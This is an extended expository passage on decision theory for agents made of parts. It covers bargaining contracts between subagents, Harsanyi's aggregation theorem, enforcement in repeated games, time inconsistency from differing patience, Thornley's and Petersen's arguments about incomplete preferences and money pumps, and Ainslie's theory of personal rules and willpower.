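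The parts still have to decide how to divide such gains, and their utility functions don't determine the division, because each function's zero point and unit are arbitrary. Soares accepted that one would also need to know what the parts consider fair. He also accepted that many existing systems pass up such gains. In Wentworth's example, the pancreas and the thalamus do not negotiate side payments of energy. Soares's claim was about parts clever enough to notice a gain and want it.

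### Harsanyi's theorem and fixed weights

If the parts become one utility maximizer, a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 describes its utility function. Harsanyi assumed that the preferences of each part and of the whole over lotteries satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, and that the whole is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every part is. It follows that the whole's utility is a weighted sum of the parts' utilities, with the same weights for every choice. If the whole also prefers one lottery to another whenever some part does and no part has the opposite preference, all the weights are positive.

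The weights are constant because the whole and its parts all value lotteries by their expected utility. By the indifference assumption, the whole's utility depends only on the parts' utilities. If a coin toss decides between two outcomes, each part's expected utility is halfway between its utilities for those outcomes, and the same is true of the whole. This can hold for every pair of outcomes only if an extra unit of utility for one part adds the same amount to the whole's utility however well off the parts already are.

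A whole that dislikes inequality, for example, might prefer a guaranteed utility of 1.5 for each of its two parts to a coin toss that gives 3 to one and 0 to the other. But each part has an expected utility of 1.5 either way and is indifferent, so Harsanyi's assumptions require the whole to be indifferent too.

The pizza contract fits this pattern. If David and John count equally, the toppings from cheese to sausage are worth 0, 3, 5, 4 and 8, which gives the ranking they get when both give up their vetoes. If David counts twice as much as John, pepperoni and anchovy are worth 7 each and mushroom is worth 4, which matches the draw in which David keeps his veto. The second weights make both draws optimal, so the random contract does as well as a single maximizer that uses those weights and breaks ties by lottery.

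The same holds for efficient bargains in general. When the parts can randomize, the average payoffs available to them form a convex set, meaning that any mixture of two available outcomes is also available. For any efficient point in this set, there are weights on the parts' payoffs that give that point the highest weighted sum. The parts' bargain therefore determines the weights, and if they carry out the whole plan, the same weights explain everything they do under it.

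The punishments in the previous section don't meet the conditions of Harsanyi's theorem. Under grim trigger, the whole ignores a preference that all its parts share. Under the one-period penance, it respects such preferences, but the weights it gives to the parts' utilities change with the history of play, so it lacks the single set of preferences that the theorem requires.

However, Harsanyi assumed that the whole has consistent preferences and did not derive them from what the parts do. The bargaining argument has to provide that derivation.

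### What the contract takes for granted

Wentworth and Lorell point out several weaknesses in their own argument. One is that John and David trade myopically, accepting any swap they both like without considering later offers, yet they sign a contract only because of later offers. This could make sense if a designer, evolution or a training process chose the preferences in advance for a system that then trades myopically. Otherwise, the parts should also look ahead when they trade.

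Parts that look ahead will value some things for what they can get in exchange. If many vegetarians are offering sausage pizzas for mushroom ones, a mushroom pizza is worth having, but its value falls as the time for trading runs out. It would also change with news about the number of vegetarians. The parts would therefore have to commit to a policy that covers changing circumstances rather than to a fixed list of toppings.

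The argument also assumes that John and David agree about which offers are likely. If David expects few chances to swap mushroom for anchovy and John expects many, no probabilities may appeal to both. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that differing beliefs would also make bets and insurance possible, which might repair the argument, but they don't work this out. Harsanyi's theorem is similarly limited because it uses lotteries whose probabilities everyone accepts.

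Some parts have nothing to trade. One commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* imagines John and David dying on a desert island, with a boat coming that can take only one of them. If neither cares about the other, neither will agree to let the other be saved, and the loser can't be compensated later because he will be dead. A lottery for the seat could still appeal to both beforehand, but the loser would have a strong reason to ignore the result.

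Wentworth and Lorell admit that bargaining can break down. They show that a better arrangement exists, but the parts may fail to agree on which better arrangement to adopt.

Another commenter on the post doubts that the parts would always sign a contract even if a good one existed. The effort of writing a contract may outweigh the gain, which is only 0.05 per evening in the pizza example. The commenter also cites a 1983 theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite about a seller and a buyer who each know privately what a good is worth to them, when either might value it more. No bargaining procedure can guarantee that they trade whenever the buyer values the good more, unless an outsider subsidizes the trade or compels someone to take part. Each side gains from misstating its value to get a better price, which sometimes prevents a trade that would have helped both.

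For example, suppose both values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Even under the best procedure, the two trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least a quarter, and they lose about a sixth of the possible gains. John and David would face the same difficulty if they had to negotiate a price for a veto without knowing how much the other dislikes anchovy. Private information also makes the best available agreement depend on the past in the models by Chassang and by Li and colleagues. Parts of one system might know more about each other than two strangers do, and the theorem doesn't apply if they know each other's values exactly.

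### Who enforces the contract

All of this assumes that the parts keep their contracts. Suppose the last offer of the evening is anchovy, and John and David have mushroom. John gets 1 if he keeps his promise to allow the swap and 2 if he vetoes it. If nothing outside the pair holds him to the contract, and they will never share another pizza, he will veto the swap. David can foresee this, so he has no reason to give John anything in return for the promise.

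They can keep the contract going if they share a pizza every week. Suppose that they repeat the random draw each time, and that any improper veto ends the contract for good. Cheating gains a part at most 1 today and costs it 3/64 every week afterward, so both keep the contract if

(3/64) × δ/(1−δ) ≥ 1

which requires δ to be at least 64/67, or about 0.96. In the prisoner's dilemma, grim trigger needed only 0.5. A small gain from cooperation can support only a small temptation, so the parts have to be very patient to hold on to it.

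The random draw is also a problem. If John and David drew only once and the result let David keep his veto permanently, John would average 3.16 from then on. He would get 3.23 without a contract, so he would abandon the contract. Parts that enforce their own contracts must each expect to gain from continuing, whatever has happened so far, so they can't draw a ranking at the start and keep it forever the way the original argument suggests.

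If the threat of returning to the old vetoes enforces the contract, the agent has a single ranking only as long as no part cheats. After an improper veto, the agent returns to incomplete preferences and loses the gain from the contract, as under a grim trigger strategy. Whether the parts would instead forgive the offender and sign again, perhaps for a payment, is a separate question.

These problems don't arise if a designer can fix the parts' behavior in advance, or if the parts can irreversibly rewrite themselves. Wentworth and Lorell allow for the second case by mentioning self-modification as well as contracts. For other composite agents, the bargaining argument depends on the same threats it was supposed to make unnecessary.

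### Parts that differ in patience

Even if the parts never break a contract, fixed weights need not make the whole consistent over time. Suppose both parts get the same payoff from whatever the whole chooses, and the whole gives them equal weight, but one has a discount factor of 0.9 and the other 0.5. If the whole can have 10 now or 14 in the next period, it compares

10 + 10 = 20 with 14 × (0.9 + 0.5) = 19.6

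and takes the 10. If it chooses in advance between 10 in one period and 14 in two, it compares

10 × (0.9 + 0.5) = 14 with 14 × (0.81 + 0.25) = 14.84

and prefers the 14. When the next period arrives, the 10 is available immediately, and a whole that still weighs its parts equally will change its mind and take it.

Neither part would reverse itself like this, because the patient one always prefers the 14 and the impatient one always prefers the 10. The agent reverses because the impatient part cares so little about distant payoffs that the patient part dominates decisions about them, while both parts influence decisions about the present.

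Jackson and Yariv (2015), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, prove that this problem extends beyond weighted sums. If the parts differ in patience, every method of combining their utility functions that respects unanimous preferences and doesn't let one part dictate is time-inconsistent. They call a method time-consistent, roughly, if delaying two streams of payoffs by the same amount doesn't change how it ranks them.

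Jackson and Yariv (2011), in the working paper version, show that the whole can't adopt an intermediate discount factor, because it would then reject some changes that every part prefers. Suppose one part cares only about the present, with a discount factor of 0, and the other doesn't discount at all, with a discount factor of 1. Both gain 1 from a change that adds 1 in the first period, takes away 6 in the second and adds 6 in the third. But a whole with a discount factor of 0.5 values the change at 1 − 3 + 1.5, a loss of 0.5, and rejects it. Majority voting fails because it can produce cycles. With a third part whose discount factor is 0.5, the working paper constructs three streams such that a majority prefers the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

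Defenders of the bargaining view can reasonably reply that the parts could agree on a complete plan at the start and stick to it. In the example, they would plan to choose 14 in two periods over 10 in one, and in the next period they would refuse the 10. This plan maximizes one fixed utility function over dated payoffs and has no reversals that a trader could exploit.

Millner and Heal (2015), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, distinguish time consistency from time invariance. Time consistency requires a plan that is best on one date to remain best on every later date. Time invariance requires preferences to stay the same when all the dates shift. An individual with a constant discount factor has both, but a group whose members differ in patience may have to choose between them. If the group resets its members to equal weight in every period, its preferences are time invariant but it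 abandons its plans. Keeping the original plan makes the group time consistent, but it then chooses differently on different dates between the same amounts at the same delays. For example, it takes 10 now over 14 next period on the first date, but waits for the 14 on the second.

Keeping the original plan puts the impatient part at a growing disadvantage. In the second period, the plan gives the patient part a weight of 0.9 and the impatient part a weight of 0.5, and the ratio between them grows by a factor of 1.8 each period. After ten periods, the patient part counts for more than 350 times as much. The impatient part agreed to this at the start, when it hardly cared about the tenth period, but when that period arrives it would gain a lot from breaking the agreement. So differences in patience don't rule out a single maximizer, but they make it depend even more on enforcement.

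Such differences are probably common. Jackson and Yariv mention Martin Browning's estimate, from Canadian data, that the wife of a 65-year-old man can expect to live about 50% longer than he will, which gives the two different reasons to save. They also suggest that motives within one person may differ in patience, which could explain some of the inconsistency psychologists observe in individuals.

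*Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (Jackson and Yariv, 2014) reports an experiment on how people combine such preferences. According to the working paper, 60 subjects each made 38 choices between two sets of payoffs for a group of three. Each subject's choice determined what someone else in the laboratory earned, so subjects had no stake in their own decisions. Jackson and Yariv controlled how patient each group member was by building the discounting into the payoffs, so nobody had to wait for a payment.

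In one choice, a member with a discount factor of 0.2 and another with 0.9 would either get 105 each immediately or get a later payment worth 32 to the first and 144 to the second. The third member got 80 in either case. A second choice delayed both options by one period, so the earlier payment was worth 21 to the first member and 95 to the second, and the later one was worth 6 and 130. A subject who maximized the group's total would take the earlier payment in the first choice and the later one in the second. More than a third of the subjects did this. Over three such pairs of choices, 75% of subjects showed a present bias, meaning that they favored the earlier payment more when it was immediate, and only one subject was fully consistent.

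Just under a third chose as if they cared only about the total. The rest also disliked unequal payoffs to some degree, a preference that no fixed weighted sum of the payoffs can represent. The experiment confirms that people who balance other people's interests tend to produce the predicted reversals. It doesn't show that parts with their own interests would reach the same result by bargaining, because the group members had no say in the choices.

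Households come closer to that situation, since their members do negotiate. In *Consume Now or Later?* (2014), Abi Adams, Laurens Cherchye, Bram De Rock and Ewout Verriest asked whether apparent inconsistencies over time come from individuals whose own preferences are inconsistent, or from couples whose members differ in patience and renegotiate. They used a revealed-preference test, which checks whether any preferences of a given form could have produced a set of recorded purchases. They could explain the observed spending by modeling the household as more than one person, with each member discounting the future at a constant rate. A two-person model has more freedom to fit the data than a one-person model, so some improvement was to be expected. Still, the result suggests that couples who have every opportunity to bargain may keep revising their plans for years.

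## The view that dependence on history is stable and does no harm

Wentworth argued in *Why Subagents?* (2019) that a composite agent's choices can depend on its past without the agent ever losing anything by its trades. He later gave up the essay's conclusion, but others have since defended a version of this view with better rules for choosing.

### A committee with vetoes

Wentworth's example is a committee that orders pizza. One member cares only about getting pepperoni and the other only about getting mushrooms, and each can veto any change. The committee would trade plain cheese for either topping, and either topping for a pizza with both. But if it has one topping and is offered the other instead, the member who wants the current topping vetoes the swap. The committee's choice between the two therefore depends on which it already has.

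This committee always keeps what it has, whereas an indifferent one would swap back and forth as long as swapping was free. Economists associate a similar rule with Truman Bewley. According to *Subjective Complexity Under Uncertainty* (2020), a person who satisfies Bewley's "inertia condition" has a default option and gives it up only for something that their incomplete preferences rank higher.

As with John and David, no trader can lead this committee through a cycle of trades. Wentworth also argued that for any preferences over finitely many options that contain no cycles, one can construct a veto committee with exactly those preferences. Each member scores every option, and the committee prefers one option to another if it scores at least as high with everyone and higher with someone. Here the pepperoni and mushroom members could score cheese (0, 0), pepperoni (1, 0), mushroom (0, 1) and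 both toppings (1, 1). A single member wouldn't be enough, because one set of scores would either rank mushroom against pepperoni or tie them. Mathematicians call the smallest number of rankings that works the dimension of the ordering, which is two here. The constructed members need not match the agent's real parts. For example, a hundred people who fall into two camps behave like a committee of two.

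### The past as a hidden state

The committee's choice depends only on what it has now, but other choices depend on how the agent reached its current state. Wentworth imagines a traveler who prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but has the reverse preference after coming from Philadelphia. He splits New York into two states, one for each way of arriving. The traveler can't move directly between these two states, so the apparent reversal becomes a gap in the ranking, which a veto committee can represent. The same method works for any agent whose choices depend on its past, if the states are split until each includes the part of the past that matters.

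A market like Alice and Bob's also has a hidden state, which is who owns what. Suppose Alice always keeps 80% of her wealth in peppers and 20% in mushrooms, while Bob does the reverse. Each unit of either good costs $1, and they have $100 between them. If Alice won an early bet and now owns $75, together they hold 65 peppers and 35 mushrooms. If Bob won the bet and owns $75 instead, they hold 35 peppers and 65 mushrooms, at the same prices and total wealth. Neither trader will give money back to the other, so the market keeps whichever distribution the bet produced. The market has no representative consumer, but on Wentworth's account this doesn't make it wasteful.

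He expected such agents to be common. Evolution and competition tend to remove agents that waste resources, but dependence on the past isn't wasteful in itself, so these pressures need not remove it. He suggested that a committee might often be a better model of an agent, including a person, than a single maximizer. He left open whether the argument could be extended to choices under uncertainty.

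### A gain that the committee passes up

Wentworth and Lorell later used the pizza contract to argue that incomplete preferences do cause harm. Two short series of offers show where the harm arises. Suppose each committee member values their preferred topping at $10 and the other at nothing, and the committee starts with a mushroom pizza.

In the souring pump, which the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested in 1997, a trader offers to swap the committee's mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one. If the committee refuses, the offers end. If it accepts, the trader offers the mushroom pizza back for a dollar from each member. The committee doesn't rank pepperoni against mushroom, and the fee is too small to change that. An agent that picked arbitrarily between unranked options might accept both swaps and end up with its original pizza and less money. The veto committee avoids this loss by refusing the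 first swap.

In the sweetening pump, the trader makes the same first offer, but if the committee accepts, the trader then offers to swap the mushroom pizza back and pay each member a dollar. The committee again refuses the first swap, because pepperoni is no improvement on mushroom. It loses nothing, but it misses a sure gain, since the two swaps would have left it with the same mushroom pizza and a dollar for each member.

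### Remembering what one turned down

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher, argued in 2023 that the veto committee's incomplete preferences are harmless and that the fault lies in how it chooses. He proposed a different rule, under which the agent never chooses anything it ranks below an option it has already turned down. In the souring pump, an agent following this rule that has given up mushroom for pepperoni must keep the pepperoni, because it ranks mushroom minus a dollar below the mushroom pizza it turned down.

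This rule never makes the agent act against a preference. Suppose the agent has turned down A and must now choose between B and C. The rule could make it act against a preference only if it excluded B, because B is worse than A, and left the agent with C, which is worse than B. But then both B and C would be worse than A, and an agent that foresaw this choice would have kept A. So whenever the rule excludes an option, the agent has another that it doesn't rank lower.

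The proof assumes that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, that it knows which offers are coming, and that it can predict its own later choices. If the agent loses a dollar because it didn't know about later offers, Thornley attributes the loss to that ignorance rather than to a defect in its preferences.

The agent also needs a memory. Two agents may each have a pepperoni pizza and get the same offer to pay a dollar to swap it for a mushroom pizza. The one that gave up a mushroom pizza earlier must refuse, while the one that had pepperoni from the start may accept. Dependence on history therefore protects the agent here, because the agent couldn't follow the rule without it.

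Avoiding the sweetening pump also requires the agent to look forward. Thornley's fuller version of the rule excludes any series of trades if another available series leads to something better. The table shows the possible outcomes of each way of choosing.

| How the agent chooses | Souring pump | Sweetening pump |
|---|---|---|
| **Arbitrarily between unranked options** | Mushroom, pepperoni, or mushroom minus $1 | Mushroom, pepperoni, or mushroom plus $1 |
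| **Trades only for improvements** | Mushroom | Mushroom |
| **Thornley's fuller rule** | Mushroom or pepperoni | Pepperoni, or mushroom plus $1 |

More broadly, Thornley found that none of the theorems he examined states that any agent that doesn't maximize expected utility is liable to choose a strategy when a better one is available. Writers on AI safety had often cited these theorems as proof of that claim. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem identifies the preferences that a utility function can represent, but doesn't address losses. The complete class theorem concerns strategies that are worse than an available alternative, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Money-pump arguments do concern losses, but they are not theorems, and they depend on assumptions about how the agent chooses. Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms also assume completeness, so the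 overall case depends heavily on the money pump against incomplete preferences.

### When the agent doesn't know what offers are coming

Wentworth objected that real agents seldom know what offers they will get. When John and David turn down anchovy, for instance, they don't know whether anyone will offer them pepperoni later.

Thornley replied that an agent can treat its uncertain future as a lottery. Suppose the committee believes that if it swaps mushroom for pepperoni, there is a 50% chance that the trader will then offer the mushroom pizza back plus a dollar, and that it would accept. The swap is then worth $5.50 on average to each member. Keeping the mushroom pizza is worth $10 to the mushroom member and nothing to the pepperoni member. Neither choice is better for both members, so the committee may keep what it has without making a mistake.

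Another participant in the discussion objected that refusing the swap still looks like a mistake. Half the time the swap leads to something the committee prefers to mushroom, and the other half to something it can't rank against mushroom, so the swap never leads to anything worse.

Thornley answers that a principle requiring the swap would produce cycles. Suppose an agent must prefer one option to another if, however a coin lands, the first option's result is either better than the second's or unranked against it, and is better for at least one side of the coin. The following four options illustrate the cycle.

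| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Pepperoni | Pepperoni |
| **2** | Pepperoni minus $1 | Mushroom plus $1 |
| **3** | Mushroom | Mushroom |
| **4** | Mushroom minus $1 | Pepperoni plus $1 |

By this principle, the agent must prefer option 1 to option 2, option 2 to option 3, option 3 to option 4, and option 4 to option 1. These preferences form a cycle, so a trader can repeatedly exploit an agent that follows the principle to avoid missing a gain. The critic's principle is therefore too strong, though the regret behind it is understandable.

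### Petersen's theorems

Thornley's argument covers particular kinds of offers, but the economist Sami Petersen generalized it to any finite series of choices. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (Petersen 2023) calls an agent invulnerable if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences would permit doing so.

His rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies to whole plans. At each point, the agent considers the plans still open to it and keeps those that are acceptable by its present preferences. It may follow any of these that no other plan had beaten at an earlier point. This condition only breaks ties, so it never requires the agent to choose something it ranks lower.

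The test for an acceptable plan comes from *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (Bradley, 2015). The agent first discards every option that is worse than another, and then any remaining option that it finds exactly as good as a discarded one. For example, someone might prefer tea with a biscuit to plain tea, find plain tea and coffee equally good, and have no view on coffee versus tea with a biscuit. Under Bradley's test, they discard the plain tea and then the coffee. If preferences are transitive, the coffee is already worse than the tea with a biscuit, so the second step changes the result only when preferences aren't transitive. Bradley requires a weaker condition than transitivity, roughly that if each option in a cycle is at least as good as the one before, none is strictly better than the one before.

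Petersen proves that, under certainty, an agent following his rule will end up only with outcomes that were acceptable when it started, even if it reconsiders its plan at every step. Under uncertainty, the agent's plans remain consistent in the same way, provided that the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent intends to do afterward. An agent that works backward from predictions of its own later choices doesn't need this condition, so the result then also covers cases where somebody else predicts the agent's plan and acts on the prediction. His later journal article on the subject, *Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom*, is forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*.

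### Whether the gaps close over time

An agent might avoid losses in this way only by gradually turning into a maximizer with complete preferences. Petersen calls this trammelling and argues that it is limited.

His argument about an agent that knows what choices it may face is conceptual, and he warns readers to judge it as such. He imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water, each five meters away in a different direction. Once the mule starts walking toward the hay, anyone can predict that it will end up there, but it could have gone to the water instead.

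Petersen proves theorems for an agent that faces choices it had never considered. If these choices involve only outcomes it was already aware of, no gaps in its preferences close, but new outcomes can close some. For instance, an agent might swap a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni one, believing this is the final offer, and then unexpectedly be offered the chance to swap back for a dollar. It must refuse, because it could have kept the mushroom pizza and the dollar, so it has to choose pepperoni over an option it doesn't rank lower.

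To show that this can only go so far, Petersen sorts the outcomes into classes. The agent can rank any two outcomes in the same class, but no two from different classes. For example, mushroom pizzas with various cash bonuses might form one class and pepperoni pizzas with various bonuses another. He proves that the agent can always choose between at least as many outcomes as there are classes, because the best outcome in each class stays open. The theorem does not cover chance events.

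But many veto committees don't fit this theorem. Wentworth's committee can rank cheese against mushroom and cheese against pepperoni, but not mushroom against pepperoni, so the classes the theorem requires don't exist. Any option that everyone likes least causes the same problem. A weaker result of Petersen's still applies. Under it, an agent can still choose freely between outcomes it doesn't rank against each other, if no other outcome is better than any of them.

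### What the agent looks like from outside

Critics think that memory, in practice, removes the difference between incomplete and complete preferences. One reader of Thornley's argument observed that an agent with incomplete preferences and a memory will look more and more like one with complete preferences as its past choices accumulate. In a comment on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth objected that Petersen's proposal "frontloads all the trammelling", because the agent somehow picks one of the acceptable plans at the start and from then on behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan.

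Petersen replied that no complete ranking predicts what the agent might do. Offered mushroom, mushroom plus a dollar, or pepperoni, the agent will take one of the last two. Taking pepperoni doesn't show that it prefers pepperoni, because another time it might take the mushroom and the dollar. Nor is it indifferent between those two options, because an indifferent agent would always choose pepperoni plus a dollar over mushroom plus a dollar, and this agent might choose either.

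He also gives an example with two choices in a row. In terms of pizza, the agent chooses mushroom or pepperoni on each of two evenings, and gets a dollar for choosing pepperoni on the first and another for choosing mushroom on the second. His rule permits every sequence except mushroom then pepperoni, which earns nothing, because the agent could have had the same two pizzas in the other order and two dollars as well.

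This example partly supports Wentworth. Each permitted pattern also fits some maximizer: one that values pepperoni at least a dollar more than mushroom, one that values mushroom at least a dollar more than pepperoni, or one that cares little about the topping. Only the excluded pattern fits no such maximizer.

The same happens over a month of evenings with different bonuses, if the agent knows the bonuses in advance and cares only about how many pizzas of each kind it eats and how much money it collects. However many mushroom pizzas it chooses, it does best to eat them on the evenings when the mushroom bonus minus the pepperoni bonus is highest. An agent that put one fixed price on the difference between the toppings would do the same.

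After watching the agent for a few weeks, an observer could therefore predict its choices for the rest of the month about as well as if it had a utility function. The observer could not predict a new copy's choices as well, because the copy might settle on a different price. Petersen is right that the agent's preferences don't determine its choices, but Wentworth's description seems accurate for a single known series of choices.

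Thornley questions whether reliably choosing an option amounts to preferring it. An agent that really preferred pepperoni to mushroom minus a dollar would pay for a higher chance of getting pepperoni instead, but an agent that always keeps pepperoni after turning down mushroom might be unwilling to. The distinction matters to him because he wants to deliberately give AI systems such gaps in their preferences.

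### Where the defense stops

Petersen points out that his results don't rely on an agent having parts, and that a group with incomplete preferences differs from an individual with them. An individual can pick arbitrarily between pepperoni every night and mushroom every night, because neither is worse by its own preferences. But each member of a committee cares a great deal which one is chosen, so the members have a conflict to settle wherever the rule leaves a free choice.

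The committee's members may not even be able to follow the rule. In the sweetening pump, the mushroom member has to let the committee give up its mushroom pizza. The pepperoni member can then veto the swap back and keep a pizza worth $10 to him, instead of getting a dollar and a mushroom pizza he doesn't want. The mushroom member can foresee this and will refuse the first swap, so looking ahead doesn't help the committee unless the pepperoni member can credibly promise not to veto the swap back.

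If the same offers come every week, he might keep such a promise for the sake of future dollars. Breaking it gains him $9 at once and costs him $1 a week afterward, if the mushroom member never trusts him again. He keeps it if

δ/(1−δ) ≥ 9

which requires δ to be at least 0.9. But the mushroom member's threat is to pass up the weekly dollar from then on, although both of them would like to have it. To collect the gain that Petersen's rule requires, the committee has to rely on a threat to do what the rule forbids.

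The same problem arises under grim trigger in the prisoner's dilemma. Both parts prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, so the two outcomes are ranked. A veto committee would accept a move from defection back to cooperation, and Thornley's and Petersen's rules would require it. Including the past defection in the description of each state doesn't change this, since both parts still get less than they could.

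The defense does cover the one-period penance, because the victim prefers it to forgiveness and the offender doesn't. The choice between them can depend on history without waste, just as the committee's choice between mushroom and pepperoni can. If each part owed the other a penance and δ were above 1/2, both would do better by canceling the penances than by serving them in turn, and Petersen's rule would require them to cancel. An agent that followed the rule after every history would never carry out a mutual punishment, so its parts would have to deter each other with penances alone.

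## The view that a person is held together by fragile personal rules

People often seem to carry out the mutual punishments that Petersen's rule forbids. For example, someone on a diet eats one biscuit, decides that the diet has failed, and finishes the packet. The American psychiatrist George Ainslie's theory of willpower can explain such episodes. He treats a person as a series of selves, each in control for a short time, who cooperate because each expects a lapse now to lead to more lapses later. This cooperation is fragile because a single lapse can change those expectations.

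### Why preferences reverse

Ainslie's theory starts with how people value delayed rewards. Under a constant discount factor, every extra day of delay takes away the same proportion of a reward's value. Psychologists have found that a hyperbolic curve describes people's choices well. Stein and Madden (2021), in *Choice bundling, unpacked*, give the formula as

value = amount / (1 + k × delay)

where a higher k means a less patient person. If k is 1 per day, the first day of delay takes away half of a reward's value, but the eleventh takes away only a twelfth of what is left.

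Suppose a person can have either 50 or, a day and a half later, 100. Three days before the 50 is due, it is worth 50/4 = 12.5 and the 100 is worth 100/5.5 = 18.2, so the person plans to wait. When the 50 is due, it is worth 50 and the 100 is worth 100/2.5 = 40, so the person takes the 50. The preference reverses half a day before the smaller reward is due. Under a constant discount factor it would never reverse, because bringing both rewards closer by the same amount of time multiplies both values by the same number.

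A review of Ainslie's book *Breakdown of Will* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of someone like the writer John Cheever, who makes plans in the morning and frustrates them in the afternoon by drinking. He wants a productive evening before and after the drinking hours. His difficulty is getting through the few hours in which he would rather drink.

*Who Are I* (He and Zhou, 2021) summarizes three ways of dealing with such reversals that the economist Robert Strotz described in the 1950s. A "spendthrift" doesn't notice the problem and makes a new plan whenever his preferences change. A "precommitter" binds himself to his first plan. A "thrift" can't bind himself, so he predicts what his later selves will do and chooses the best action given those predictions. Economists analyze the third case as a game between the selves. In this game, an intrapersonal equilibrium is a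 plan that no self wants to depart from when its turn comes.

In a single choice between the 50 and the 100, accurate prediction doesn't help the person, since he can only foresee that he will give in. Ainslie wanted to explain how people sometimes resist a temptation that is in front of them when nothing external stops them from giving in.

### Choosing for a whole series

He explains this with the personal rule, a policy such as "no drinking on weekdays" that a person keeps because one lapse would lower their expectation of keeping it later. The rule links today's choice to a series of similar ones. Suppose the choice between 50 and 100 comes up three times, two days apart. The table shows what each reward is worth to the person today.

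| | Take the 50 | Wait for the 100 |
|---|---|---|
| **Today's choice** | 50 | 40 |
| **The choice in two days** | 16.7 | 22.2 |
| **The choice in four days** | 10 | 15.4 |
| **Total** | 76.7 | 77.6 |

A person who believes he will act the same way all three times will wait. With only two choices, he would give in, since giving in twice is worth 66.7, more than the 62.2 from waiting twice. With a constant discount factor, adding more choices would never make him wait, because someone who prefers the first 50 today also prefers every later 50.

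Today's self would most like to take the 50 now and have the later selves wait, which is worth 87.6. The rule therefore works only as long as he doesn't believe he can make an exception just this once. The series of choices must also have no known end, because otherwise the rule would fail at the last choice and then at each one before it, as cooperation does in Rasmusen's games with a known final period.

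The rule only narrowly holds in this example. He gains 10 by giving in today. If giving in today made him certain to give in on the two later occasions, and waiting today made him certain to wait, he would lose 10.9 on those occasions by giving in now. So the rule holds only if waiting today raises the chance of waiting later by at least 91 percentage points. If he looks ahead over ten choices, 30 points are enough. Other things equal, a rule should therefore work better against a daily temptation than an occasional one.

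### How one lapse ends a rule

The person waits because he expects to wait in future, and he expects this largely because he has waited before. A lapse weakens that expectation, so less is at stake in the next choice and another lapse is more likely. Suppose the person who looks ahead over ten choices has lapsed, and now thinks waiting would raise his chance of waiting later by only 20 percentage points. Waiting now then protects 6.7 in expected future value, which is less than the 10 he gains by giving in, so he gives in again and has more reason to doubt that he will wait in future.

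The lapse changes neither his patience nor his options. As with grim trigger, the whole chooses differently after a defection than before it, and every self would do better if they all waited. This leaves open whether a later self could simply forgive the lapse.

An observer who knew a person's discount curve and every available reward still couldn't tell what he would choose. Ainslie accepts this in *"Eyes open" self-control*, arguing that a person's predictions of his own behavior feed back into that behavior, so one can't predict a unique set of preferences from the incentives that existed beforehand. Two people with the same discount curve may choose differently because one has a record of keeping the rule and the other doesn't.

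### Lapses as evidence about oneself

Ainslie says less about why one lapse should make the next more likely. Bénabou and Tirole (2004), in *Willpower and Personal Rules*, derive this from imperfect memory. People can't recall accurately how strong a past craving felt, so they judge their willpower by what they did. A lapse is then evidence of weak willpower, and a person who thinks his willpower is weak has less reason to try to resist the next craving.

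In their model, a person faces the same temptation on two successive days. Each morning he decides whether to try to resist it. If he tries, a craving sets in that afternoon, and he either perseveres or gives up. The following payoffs satisfy their assumptions.

| | Payoff |
|---|---|
| **Doesn't try** | 2 |
| **Tries but gives up** | 3 |
| **Tries and perseveres** | 7, minus 2 for discomfort |

People give immediate feelings more weight than they should. In the morning, the pleasure of not trying seems worth 4. In the afternoon, the discomfort feels like 2 to a strong-willed person and 4.4 to a weak-willed one. The person doesn't know in advance which he is. He finds out when he feels the craving, but by the next morning he can't recall how it felt and remembers only whether he gave up.

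On the second afternoon he has no reputation left to protect. Persevering is worth 4 more than giving up, so a strong-willed person perseveres and a weak-willed one gives up. So that morning he expects 5 from trying if he is strong and 3 if he is weak, while not trying seems to offer 4. He tries only if he thinks he is at least 50% likely to be strong.

On the first afternoon, by contrast, a weak-willed person who gives up will know the next morning that he is weak, so he won't try and will get 2 instead of 3. Persevering is therefore worth 4 + 1 = 5, which exceeds the discomfort of 4.4. If he started out at least 50% confident, he perseveres, just as a strong-willed person would.

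If he started out only 40% confident, this can't be the whole story. A success that both types always achieved would tell him nothing, so he wouldn't try again, and a weak-willed person would have no reason to persevere. In equilibrium, a weak-willed person perseveres two times in three. A success then raises his confidence to exactly 50%, because

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3) = 0.5

and the next morning he tries again 40% of the time.

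The deterrent also depends on how likely he is to remember a lapse. In this example, a weak-willed person gives up if that probability is below 0.4, no matter how confident he was. Bénabou and Tirole use this to explain why people keep diaries of their behavior or put the money for rent and food in separate envelopes, both of which make a lapse harder to forget.

A lapse in this model changes what the person knows, and he can't undo that by deciding to be lenient. Bénabou and Tirole chose a learning model partly for this reason, and partly because a repeated game between the selves has infinitely many equilibria. Any agent that learns will choose differently after different experiences, so it isn't surprising that the person's choices depend on his past. But the weak-willed person perseveres on the first day partly to mislead himself on the second, and an agent with one set of goals would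 have no reason to manipulate its own evidence in this way.

### When a rule becomes too strict

Suppose that one day in five is unusually hard, perhaps because of illness, with a discomfort of 6. Persevering on such a day is a mistake for anyone who considers only that day, since it gains just 4. Allowing for hard days, a strong-willed person can expect an average of 4.6 from trying tomorrow, and he tries if he is at least 62.5% confident.

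Suppose a strong-willed person begins a hard day 70% confident in his willpower. If tomorrow he will excuse giving up because anyone would have done it, his confidence will stay at 70% and he will try again, so he loses nothing by resting today. If he will instead treat giving up as proof of weakness, resting today means he won't try tomorrow, which lowers his utility by 2.6. Struggling on lowers it by only 2, so he struggles on. The harsh judgment is then accurate, because only a weak-willed person would give up. Both ways of judging himself are equilibria, but his utility is higher by 2 under the lenient one.

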